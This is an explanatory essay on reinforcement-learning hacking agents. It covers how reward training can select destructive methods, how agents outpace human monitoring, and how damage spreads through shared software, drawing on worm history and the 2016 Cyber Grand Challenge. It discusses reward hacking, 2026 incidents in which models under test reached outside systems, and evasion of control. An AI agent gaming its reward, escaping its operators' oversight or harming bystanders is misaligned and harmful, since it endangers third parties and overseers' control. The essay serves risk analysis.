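# Hacking agents trained by reinforcement learning: the risk that they outrun human monitoring and cause damage beyond their target

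## What the concern is, and the ideas needed to follow it

A cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions to attack or defend computer systems. Some agents follow a strategy written by people, while others learn one through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and comes to favour the actions that scored well. Defenders want such software because they have too few skilled people for the number of attacks they face, and attackers want it for much the same reasons. The concern is that if the score doesn't account for destructive behaviour, an agent may settle on a destructive way of winning, carry it out before anyone has checked it, and damage the systems of people who were never its target.

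Suppose an agent has to knock an opposing agent off a network, and the most reliable way is to disable a software library the opponent runs on. Suppose also that the method works on every copy of the library it can reach. If a few hospitals, a payroll company and several thousand strangers run the same library, their systems may go down too, even though nobody ordered it, because the agent's score didn't count that damage.

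A related worry dates back to at least August 2016, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote about the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was holding this contest between fully automatic hacking systems that day. EFF imagined an attacker creating, "perhaps even accidentally", a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help) that could discover zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, as it spread. Patching would not keep up, because many cheap connected devices cannot receive patches. Many of these devices were safe only because a human hacker would need days or weeks to break into an unpopular thermostat and would gain very little. A tool that finds flaws by itself removes that protection.

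EFF did not think the contest's systems posed much danger, since they worked on a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that none of the 2016 teams used modern machine learning. EFF's worry about a worm was therefore about automation, and did not extend to the possibility that training itself might select the harmful method.

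### Selection, speed and spread

The concern combines three claims. The first, selection, is that training on reward will sometimes favour a destructive method even when a careful one is available. The second, speed, is that the agent acts faster than people can check its actions. The third, spread, is that the damage extends beyond the target.

Each of these can be true without the others. An agent in a sealed laboratory network may learn destructive habits without harming anyone outside. A hand-written worm can spread worldwide without any learning. An agent that works slowly over weeks, with a supervisor reading every line of its logs, can still break something outsiders depend on if its score doesn't account for that dependence and the supervisor can't see it.

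Each claim also needs different evidence. Selection is a question about training, and experiments can answer much of it. Speed is a comparison of how fast the agent and the people monitoring it work. Spread depends mostly on how much software unrelated organisations share and how well their networks are separated, which would be a problem even if nobody had ever trained an agent.

### How training on reward works

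The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, set out for readers in cyber defence. It starts from a set of states, the possible situations the environment can be in: which machines are running, say, and which ones an attacker already holds. In each state the agent has some actions open to it, such as scanning a machine or adding a firewall rule. After an action the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing. Given a state, the policy fixes how likely the agent is to take each action. (Real attackers and defenders rarely see the whole state, so in practice the policy works from observations, the partial view that logs and scans provide.)

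Training looks for the policy π that makes the expected discounted return as large as possible:

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $E_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and it usually makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a success worth 10 counts for about 6 if it arrives ten steps later. So if two methods succeed equally often, the quicker one scores higher, and a blunt method may well be quicker.

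Nothing else enters the formula, so if harm to a bystander changes no $r_t$, a policy that harms bystanders scores the same as an equally successful one that spares them. If either policy is even slightly better at winning, it scores higher.

Learning this way takes thousands to millions of rounds, according to Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Each round starts from a known state and runs to its end before everything resets. Nobody can do that to a working network, so agents train in simulators, and what they learn may not hold outside them. Oesch and colleagues studied one simulator, CybORG, in which the defending agent by default sees every move the attacker makes. They added more realistic odds of detection (5% for opening a new session, for instance) and found that the odds affected how well the agent performed. They warned that an agent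 trained with the wrong odds may fail on a real network.

Designers also get the score wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example is a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race. *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards instead of learning not to bump into things, because it had no bump sensors at the rear. Similarly, a bug-hunting agent rewarded for any crash can earn the reward by finding the same easy flaw again and again, according to a summary by the AI Engineer conference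 of a 2026 talk by David Brumley, whose team won the 2016 contest.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats side effects and reward hacking as separate problems, although both begin with a faulty score. Amodei gives the example of a robot that earns points for moving a box across a room with a vase in its path (recorded in Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). The score doesn't include the vase, so the robot loses no points by knocking it over.

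An agent that beats its opponent by disabling a shared library has hacked its reward in the broad sense, because its designers did not intend it to win that way. But it is more like the robot, which does its job perfectly and breaks something on the way, than the boat, which never did its job. The agent's victory is real, so a designer who checks only whether it won will see nothing wrong. Tightening the definition of winning would fix the boat's behavior, but it does not help much here.

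Schneier observed in 2021 that most of these toy examples came from simulations, because an AI needs formal rules, a stated goal and some feedback before it can optimise anything. He thought the ambiguity of most real systems would protect them for a while. Computer networks have less of that protection than most systems because they are digital throughout and often give immediate feedback, such as whether a machine responds. Brumley also reports that half of the hand-curated challenges in the 2016 contest contained vulnerabilities nobody had known about, so even a small, expensive, artificial environment had routes to a win that nobody had planned.

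Palmer and colleagues use a Markov game to model an opponent who adapts. Each player has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on every player's actions. A policy's value therefore depends on the opponent it faces, and that opponent keeps changing. This affects the selection claim because a careful method that wins today may stop winning once the opponent closes the hole it exploits. Further training then shifts the policy towards whatever still works.

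### Two methods and a penalty

The selection claim is easier to examine with invented numbers. An agent receives a reward of 10 if its attack succeeds, and it can use either of two methods. The targeted method succeeds with probability 0.6 and harms no outsiders. The other method disables a component that the target shares with other organisations. It succeeds with probability 0.9, and each use does 50 units of harm to outsiders, whether or not the attack succeeds.

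The expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the targeted method and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for disabling the shared component, so training leads the agent to disable the shared component. This involves no malice, and no error if the score is what the designers wrote down.

The natural fix is to subtract a penalty, λ, for each unit of outside harm. Researchers study side-effect penalties like this one. Disabling the shared component is now worth 9 − 50λ, which is less than 6 when λ is greater than 0.06. Such a small penalty is enough because the harm is so large.

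But the penalty only applies to harm that the simulator registers. A simulator of one company's network may model the outside world roughly or not at all. If it registers 2 of the 50 units, disabling the shared component scores 9 − 2λ, and the penalty has to exceed 1.5, which is 25 times what is needed when all 50 are registered. If the simulator registers no outside harm, no penalty is large enough.

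If the opponent adapts and cuts the targeted method's chance of success to 0.3, that method's expected reward drops to 3. The gap between the methods grows from 3 to 6, and both thresholds double.

| Outside harm the simulator registers | Penalty needed when the targeted method succeeds 60% of the time | Penalty needed when it succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 units | above 0.06 | above 0.12 |
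| 2 of the 50 units | above 1.5 | above 3 |

A designer who chose λ = 0.1 with the complete simulator would have had a comfortable margin at the start, 6 against 4. After the defender adapts, simply by defending well, the comparison is 3 against 4, and renewed training turns the agent towards the shared component even though the penalty hasn't changed.

The example assumes that the agent tries both methods during training, which it can't do if the simulator contains no shared component. More importantly, it assumes that the destructive method works more often. Where a careful method is more reliable, reward favours it even without a penalty, and quiet, precise intrusions may often be more reliable than loud ones. Whether destructive methods tend to succeed more often is an empirical question. The arithmetic shows only that a penalty that is adequate in one simulator, against one opponent,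 may be inadequate elsewhere.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

People often run together three quite different ways in which a hacking agent could do harm.

In misuse, the agent does what its operator wants, and the operator is the problem. Shahar Avin, a lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, said in *Navigating AI Safety* (Conn, 2018) that the report defined malicious use as a deliberate attempt to cause harm with the technology. He admitted that some cases fit the definition awkwardly, such as a person who disregards a harm that comes as a side effect. Better rewards do not prevent misuse, and in many cases neither do the developer's safeguards. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that data filtering, safety training and output filters fail against an adversary who controls an open-weight model, one whose trained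 parameters anyone can download and alter.

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. In the worked example, an operator orders an attack on one target, and the agent carries out the order but also harms outsiders. That harm is an accident whether the order was lawful or criminal. The operator may have had a working off switch throughout and seen no reason to use it.

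Loss of control means that the operators can no longer direct or stop the agent. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that losing control of software is worse than losing control of hardware. A rogue robot weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but an agent that has copied itself across many networks needs neither, and defenders would have to find every copy. They add that a lone model in one data centre is as fragile as any single weapon, and that in mid-2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. In their account, loss of control could begin with a deliberate deployment that goes wrong or with an escape during development, so it can result from an accident. It can also result from misuse, because a criminal who releases an agent may not be able to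 call it back.

Most cases can be sorted by whether anyone intended the harm and whether anyone can still stop it. Commentators on the incidents of 2026, in which models under test reached external computer systems, did not always address the same question. Experts quoted in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* said the models had pursued their goals aggressively and had not spontaneously decided to attack. OpenAI, in a statement reproduced by the security firm Malwarebytes, called its own incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of loss of control. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can pursue its assigned goal throughout and still escape its operators' control, particularly where isolation and monitoring are weak. One researcher told Scientific American that both appeared to have been weak in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts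 AI models.

### People in the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Palmer and colleagues formalize keeping a human in the loop. When the agent sees a threat, it offers a network administrator a short list of access rules, and the administrator applies one or ignores them all. This keeps the decision with a person but takes time. In Conn's interview, Amodei illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that asks its owner about every object it finds. The robot never throws away anything valuable, but nobody would buy it because it asks so often. In cyber operations the delay is more than an annoyance, because the other side may act while the agent waits for approval. Vamosi, in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, a series from the company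 behind the winning 2016 system, asks how humans can stay in the loop when reaction time is key.

Putting the person on the loop removes the delay, but the person then has to notice trouble and stop it in time. According to a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), operators of defensive agents would need to see accurately what the system is doing and be able to redirect or terminate it. The system would also need to keep logs that people can audit afterwards, even though it may act faster than people can keep up with.

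Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs thirty seconds to understand one of them. A person in the loop could approve 120 actions an hour, while the agent could take 36,000. If the person is on the loop, the agent will have taken 300 more actions by the time the person understands that something is wrong. The harm depends on what those actions were. An operator can undo 300 firewall changes, but if one of the actions disabled a component on other people's machines, stopping the agent would not restore those machines.

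Slowing the agent down would only partly help with this. A request to disable a component on the target looks much like any other request, and the person who approves it may have no more information than the simulator contained about who else depends on that component.

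## How code that learned nothing spread past its target, 1988 to 2025

The best-known worms of the past four decades followed fixed instructions written by people, yet they harmed many people their creators had no quarrel with. Because nobody trained these worms, they let us study speed and spread separately from the effects of selection.

### An experiment with a bug in it

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT. *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* (Chen and Robert, 2004) describes it as a benign experiment. The worm had no target, but a bug made it copy itself much faster than Morris expected, and the copies used up processing time until many computers were useless.

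The first reports came in at nine that evening, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1989). By late the next night, researchers at Berkeley had posted patches for the software flaws it exploited. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites had removed it.

People usually say the Morris worm reached about 10% of the internet, and the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) gives 6,000 computers out of 60,000. That figure is doubtful because it reportedly began as an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 computers was more accurate, which would be 2% to 5%. The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, while Chen and Robert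 put it at up to $100 million.

Differences between computers helped to contain the worm. Perhaps three-quarters of the machines on the internet ran some version of the Unix operating system, but the worm infected only two product lines, VAX and Sun-3. It did not damage files, though experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased them. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to learn about the patches.

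### How quickly copies outrun people

A worm that picks its next victims at random grows in the same way as a simple epidemic. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected so far, and β the rate at which one infected machine infects others while nearly all the rest are still untouched. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm hasn't reached yet. Early on it is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the infection doubles every 0.69/β units of time (0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2). Later the worm wastes most of its attempts on machines it already has, and growth levels off. Starting from $I_0$ infected machines, the number at time t is

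$$I(t)=\frac{N}{1+\left(\frac{N}{I_0}-1\right)e^{-\beta t}}$$

If a worm starts on one machine, has 75,000 vulnerable machines to find, and doubles every ten minutes, it will be on 4,096 machines after two hours, or twelve doublings.

| Time since release | Growth if there were no ceiling | Machines infected, out of 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64-fold | 64 |
| 2 hours | 4,096-fold | about 3,900 (5%) |
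| 3 hours | 262,144-fold | about 58,300 (78%) |
| 4 hours | 16.8 million-fold | about 74,700 (over 99%) |

A team that stops this worm after two hours has 3,900 machines to repair. If the team spends another hour confirming that the alarm is real, it has 58,300. When code copies itself, each minute of delay adds more infected machines than the one before, until the code starts to run out of machines it can infect.

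In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly a defence would have to react to a worm modelled on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. With their settings, the formula above gives a doubling time of about 14 minutes, close to that of the invented worm. They counted a defence as successful if it kept the infection to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. To succeed, a defence that recognised and blocked the worm's traffic had to react within two hours. One that blocked traffic from machines known to carry the worm had to react within twenty minutes, because it had to identify every new victim separately.

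Both results assume that every computer on the internet takes part. When only the hundred best-connected internet providers did the blocking, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still reached 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm spread through the rest. Moore and colleagues concluded from the Code Red outbreak that human administrators could not routinely intervene in under 24 hours, and most affected machines took sixteen days to be fixed.

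Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted nearly 75,000 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum.

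Under the simple model, Slammer would have reached 90% of vulnerable machines in under three minutes. The real worm was slower because its copies competed with one another for bandwidth. Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused cut whole sites off from the internet. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and in the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The researchers found few clues to who wrote the worm and none to the author's motive.

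Administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Administrators were lucky that Slammer used a network port that little important traffic depended on. If it had travelled as web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier that would have protected anyone who installed it.

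The investigators also calculated that a worm spreading at Slammer's pace could infect all 20,000 copies of a program on the internet in under an hour. Software with fewer copies than about that had seemed a poor target for worms, because a random search would so rarely find one. By that estimate, obscure devices such as the unpopular thermostats EFF discussed had lost much of the protection of being hard to find years before EFF wrote.

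### Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

Stuxnet had a specific target. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security firm Symantec, concluded that the worm was meant to sabotage a particular industrial control system, probably in Iran. In late 2009, international inspectors found that the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran Times considered the worm the probable cause.

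Symantec traced 12,000 Stuxnet infections to five organisations in Iran, and Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reported that all of them began with ten computers. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to the Symantec figures in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Roughly 40,000 were therefore in other countries.

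Most of those computers had nothing for Stuxnet to sabotage. Its developers had chosen to make the disruptive part act only where it found particular Siemens control systems, and had programmed Stuxnet to stop spreading on a date in June 2012. The infection spread far past the target, but as far as anyone has shown, the sabotage did not.

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself, locking computers and demanding payment. Starting on 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examines its effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not the specific target. All the infected NHS organisations had Windows systems that lacked the relevant patch or were too old to receive support. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about this in March and April.

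The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and similar services, but it locked only 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection. Some had received no central advice in time, so they shut down their email and other systems as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. A good part of the damage therefore came from sensible precautions against a worm that people didn't yet understand. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. Two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients on 16 May. The Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost.

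WannaCry could have done more damage, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm's code, which stopped it from locking more devices. Some NHS organisations infected after that never lost access to anything.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread between Windows machines, according to bad.technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage*, a summary of a *Wired* article. It looked like ransomware, but it had no real means of decryption, so victims could not recover their data by paying. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military, called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility and noted that the malware had infected Russian computers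 too, as Fortune (2018) reported. If the White House was right, those infections suggest that the attackers had poor control over where the malware spread.

The shipping company Maersk estimated that NotPetya cost it up to $300 million, much of it for replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers, and the attack disrupted loading at 76 of its ports, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. The White House described the worldwide damage only as "billions of dollars". Some trade publications, such as Information Security Buzz in *NotPetya* (2019), put it at $10 billion. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Together, the $10 billion and 80% figures would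 put about $2 billion of damage outside Ukraine, although they come from different sources and may not measure the same thing.

### One component, many owners

Shared code enters the growth model as N, the number of vulnerable machines. For a worm that guesses addresses it enters a second time, because β also depends on N: the more copies of the flawed program there are, the likelier each guess is to find one. Moore, Shannon and colleagues write this as

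$$\beta=\frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

where r is the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per second and $2^{32}$ is the number of possible addresses. If twice as many organisations adopt the same program, a worm that exploits it has twice as many machines to infect and doubles in half the time.

Harm can spread through shared code without a worm. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew his work from npm, a registry of ready-made JavaScript packages, during a dispute with the messaging company Kik over a package name. One of the packages he removed, left-pad, was an eleven-line function that pads text on the left. Hundreds of builds were soon failing every minute, and thousands of packages that relied on left-pad broke, including widely used tools such as Babel and React Native, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016). The company that ran the registry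 restored left-pad from a backup, and the disruption lasted two and a half hours.

Kik was among the victims. Its head of messenger, whose account appears in the forum thread *I've liberated my modules* (2016), found out when his team's builds began to fail because they used a tool that relied on left-pad through a long chain of other packages. A developer who chooses ten packages may depend on 1,110 if each of those uses ten more, and each of those another ten. The left-pad incident is a mild, real counterpart to the imagined attack on a shared library, though Koçulu was not attacking anyone and had no list of who would be affected.

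In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, some forty times as many as WannaCry hit. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reports Microsoft's explanation that the disruption was so wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Those customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. The share of machines affected is a poor guide to harm when the machines belong to organisations that everybody else relies on. The outage also drew in Microsoft, whose *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) points out that this "was not a Microsoft incident" and then describes the company's help with repairs.

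Many devices were working again within days, but Foley (2024), in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, expected the full clean-up to take weeks or even months.

The update included malware signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise an attack. Slammer's investigators had argued that only automatic defences could keep up with a fast worm, and distributing signatures quickly is one way to provide them. Chen and Robert had warned in 2004 that an automatic response to a false alarm could do the wrong thing. CrowdStrike's error was of a different kind but had a similar consequence. A system that can update millions of machines before a worm reaches them will spread a faulty update just as quickly.

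The Shai-Hulud attack, which appeared in the npm registry in September 2025, spread like a worm and exploited the dependence on shared packages that left-pad had exposed. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how it stole developers' credentials and used them to put malicious code into other packages under those developers' names. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traced the attack to a single package and reported over 180 compromised packages. On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500. These are counts of packages, and the number of machines that installed them may be much larger.

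A second wave of Shai-Hulud began on 21 November and went undetected for three days. By then it had spread through more than 350 developers' accounts to between 492 and 1,000 packages, depending on the count, according to BeyondMachines. Its recovery time is hard to measure, unlike left-pad's two and a half hours. A registry can take down an infected package, but a stolen credential remains useful until its owner replaces it, and the owner may not know it was stolen.

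### What learning would add

Wide damage requires many machines with something in common and a way to reach them faster than people can respond. Both existed long before anyone trained a cyber agent. The damage can happen without learning, malice or even an attacker, so anyone who argues that reinforcement learning makes this danger worse has to say what learning adds.

Reinforcement learning could lead to this kind of damage without a person making the bad decision. Morris misjudged how fast his program would copy itself, and NotPetya's developers released something they could not confine or did not care to. Stuxnet's developers took more care to limit its effects. In each case, the harmful property or the restraint came from a human choice or error that someone could in principle have caught by reading the code. A trained agent can use a destructive method simply because that method scored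 best in training, so there may be no such decision to find.

Another possible answer is adaptation. The measures that worked against these worms relied on the code staying the same. A single patch closed Slammer's way in, and WannaCry's copies all had the same kill switch. Patches and kill switches would be less likely to permanently stop an agent that could look for a second flaw after losing the first, though these outbreaks don't show how much less likely.

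Other limits have little to do with whether the attacker learns. Congestion would slow any program that copies itself as aggressively as Slammer did. The variety of systems on the internet also limits spread, although experts have long disagreed about how much. In eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, some thought the internet had become too mixed for one worm to infect so many kinds of machine, while Mark Rasch, who prosecuted Morris, thought it just as vulnerable as in 1988. Variety would hinder an agent able to attack several kinds of system less than it hindered Morris's worm, but such an agent would probably spread more slowly. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, and its small size was a major reason it spread so fast. Code Red was about ten times as big, and Nimda, another worm of 2001, was more than a hundred times as big. An agent that carried a trained model with it would usually be far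 larger than any of them.

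## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and the military plans that followed

A worm such as Slammer exploits one flaw and can't find another. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge offered $2 million for a machine that could. More than a hundred teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, use them to attack rivals, and repair their own copies of the programs.

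The final was a game of capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a secret from the target. Each machine ran its own copies of the same network programs. A machine could prove a break-in by controlling what a rival's program did as it crashed, or by making the program leak four bytes from a secret page of memory. DARPA created all 82 programs for the contest, along with a simplified operating system to run them. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, whose machine came third, point out in *Mechanical Phish* (2018) that programs could make seven kinds of request to that system, whereas Linux allows more than 300.

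DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) required staff to remove every wireless device from the arena and disconnect every cable that crossed its boundary. Results left the arena over a one-way link. The teams lost access to their machines at 3 p.m. the day before the contest, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016). The machines then played 96 rounds of about 270 seconds each, with no human help allowed.

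### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the challenge. It looked for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. A symbolic executor treats the input as an unknown in an equation and solves for the value that would send the program down a particular branch. If a program continues only if four bytes of input match a certain number, a fuzzer guessing blindly has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. A symbolic executor can often compute the number, but it is slow, so it helps to use it only where fuzzing stops making progress.

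*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs Mayhem discovered and symbolic execution found 33%. Brumley warns that these figures overstate the fuzzer's contribution, because it often made the final discovery only after the symbolic executor had reached a promising part of the code.

Mayhem repaired programs by adding general protections throughout and safety checks where it had found bugs. It replayed test cases on each repaired version to see whether the program still worked and how much slower it had become. A decision process then chose which repaired version to run, if any. Team members told Vamosi they had reasoned that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so Mayhem should patch. It also sent rivals crashes it couldn't turn into break-ins, to try to make them waste a round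 patching.

People worked out those tactics and wrote them down, though press accounts have blurred this. In an article on military hacking, the Center for Public Integrity introduces Mayhem in a passage about machine learning and follows its story with a warning that such systems are prone to cheating. But Brumley, one of Mayhem's builders, mentions no machine learning in it and writes that the machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability "it has been programmed to look for". Shoshitaishvili and colleagues gave their own machine a list of crash types it could exploit and several techniques for each. *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson's slides on the runner-up, Xandra, includes a box labelled "GameMaster AI", but the box contains rules for selecting, submitting and withdrawing patches.

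The systems came closest to learning in their fuzzers. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that Xandra's team and at least three others used the fuzzer AFL. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and alters that input further, which is trial and error with selection. This produces a set of test inputs for one program but doesn't change the strategy that the machine's programmers wrote. So the top three were scripted systems, consistent with Schneier's statement that no team in 2016 used modern machine learning.

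### What it cost to break your own service

For each program in each round, a machine scored

$$\text{score}=100\times A\times S\times E,\qquad E=1+\frac{n}{6}$$

A is availability, from 0 to 1. S is 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. E rises with n, the number of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped design the scoring, explain in *House Rules* (2018) that the score had to include availability because a program that does nothing has perfect security. The organisers ran each replacement program through test cases and lowered A if the replacement gave wrong answers or used over 5% more time or memory than the original. They also held back every replacement for a round so that rivals could inspect it, and A was zero during that round.

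| One program, one round | A | S | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, nobody breaks in | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Left alone, a rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Working patch, and break-ins against all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Secure patch that halves availability | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Program down, despite break-ins against all six rivals | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A patch that halved availability therefore lost as many points as a break-in. Suppose a rival was breaking into a program every round, so that the program earned 100 points per round. Replacing it lost 100 points once, after which the patched version earned 200A points per round, where A was its availability. A perfect patch made up the loss in one round, and a patch with A at 0.75 took two. With A at 0.5 or less, the patch never made up the loss. If nobody was attacking, even a perfect patch lost 200 points.

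That last case was common, because competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had their machine patch every program as soon as it could. They later calculated that it would have won if it had waited to patch each program until it had launched its own attack on it, with a score of 271,506 to Mayhem's 270,042.

A pseudonymous analyst, fuzyll (2016), calculated from the round-by-round data in *the only winning move* that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 and come third. That estimate may be too high, since some attacks that failed on patched programs could have worked on unpatched ones. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues separately calculated a score of 255,678, which would also have come third. Davidson ranks Mayhem first of the seven machines in availability and sixth in both attack and defence. The best attacker, Mechanical Phish,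 was fifth in availability.

DARPA's score penalized a team only for breaking its own services, though heavily enough to decide the prizes. One team's attacks, once they had scored, left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which used up processing time and could slow the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues call this a "clever hack" but did not measure whether it worked. They had limited the number of attacks to block the obvious version of the tactic, flooding a rival with traffic, but had not planned for this one. It was hard to trace because the slow program might not be the one under attack.

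Slowing a rival added nothing to a team's own score, but prizes depended on rank. An agent trained to finish first would therefore have a reason to favour the endless loop, if it worked, while an agent trained to maximise its points would not. A designer could easily make winning the training goal without noticing the difference.

The contest also produced a small case of collateral damage. To stop rivals from studying its patches, Mechanical Phish included an instruction in them that froze a common emulator, a program that imitates a processor. The organisers' display system used the same emulator, so it froze too. The scoring formula didn't account for the display.

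### What kept the damage inside

The competition confined the machines in several ways. They could only replace a program, install a network filter, or attack each rival service up to ten times a round. They lost points for breaking their own services, and they had no connection to anything outside. The artificial operating system was a further safeguard because, as GrammaTech notes, it would have made the machines useless if they had ever got out.

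An agent on a live network doesn't have the isolation that the contest provided. Scoring it on whether services keep working is also much harder there. In 2016 each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, and the organisers had the original program to compare against. Nobody has such tests for a stranger's payroll system, and even the owner may not know which parts depend on which others. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* mentions networks where staff are not allowed to run an ordinary scan because it might crash a server that does something important, "though no one is quite sure what". Referees could also pause the whole contest if something looked wrong. An operator on a live network may be able to stop the agent, but can't stop everyone else from using the network while finding out what the agent did.

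A scripted system would also lose those protections, so most of this danger comes from live networks rather than from learning. But a scripted system has a fixed set of actions. Even on a real network, a reviewer could have gone through Mechanical Phish's list of techniques and checked what each would do to outsiders. A designer can give a learning agent a short list too, but training, not a programmer, determines which actions it chooses and in what order, and an agent allowed to type arbitrary commands has no short list.

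Another difference is that in 2016 the score influenced the machines through people, who read the rules, argued about them and sometimes guessed wrong. Somebody had to think of the endless loop and decide to use it. Training a learning agent adjusts its policy directly to raise the score, so the agent could find such a trick without anyone thinking of it first. Nobody trained an agent on this contest, so we can only guess whether one would have found the loop.

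### The machine that fell silent

Scripted systems don't always do what their makers expect. Partway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting patches and attacks. Its team could see from the power readings that the computers were busy and asked to restart them. The referees found no fault in the contest's own equipment and refused.

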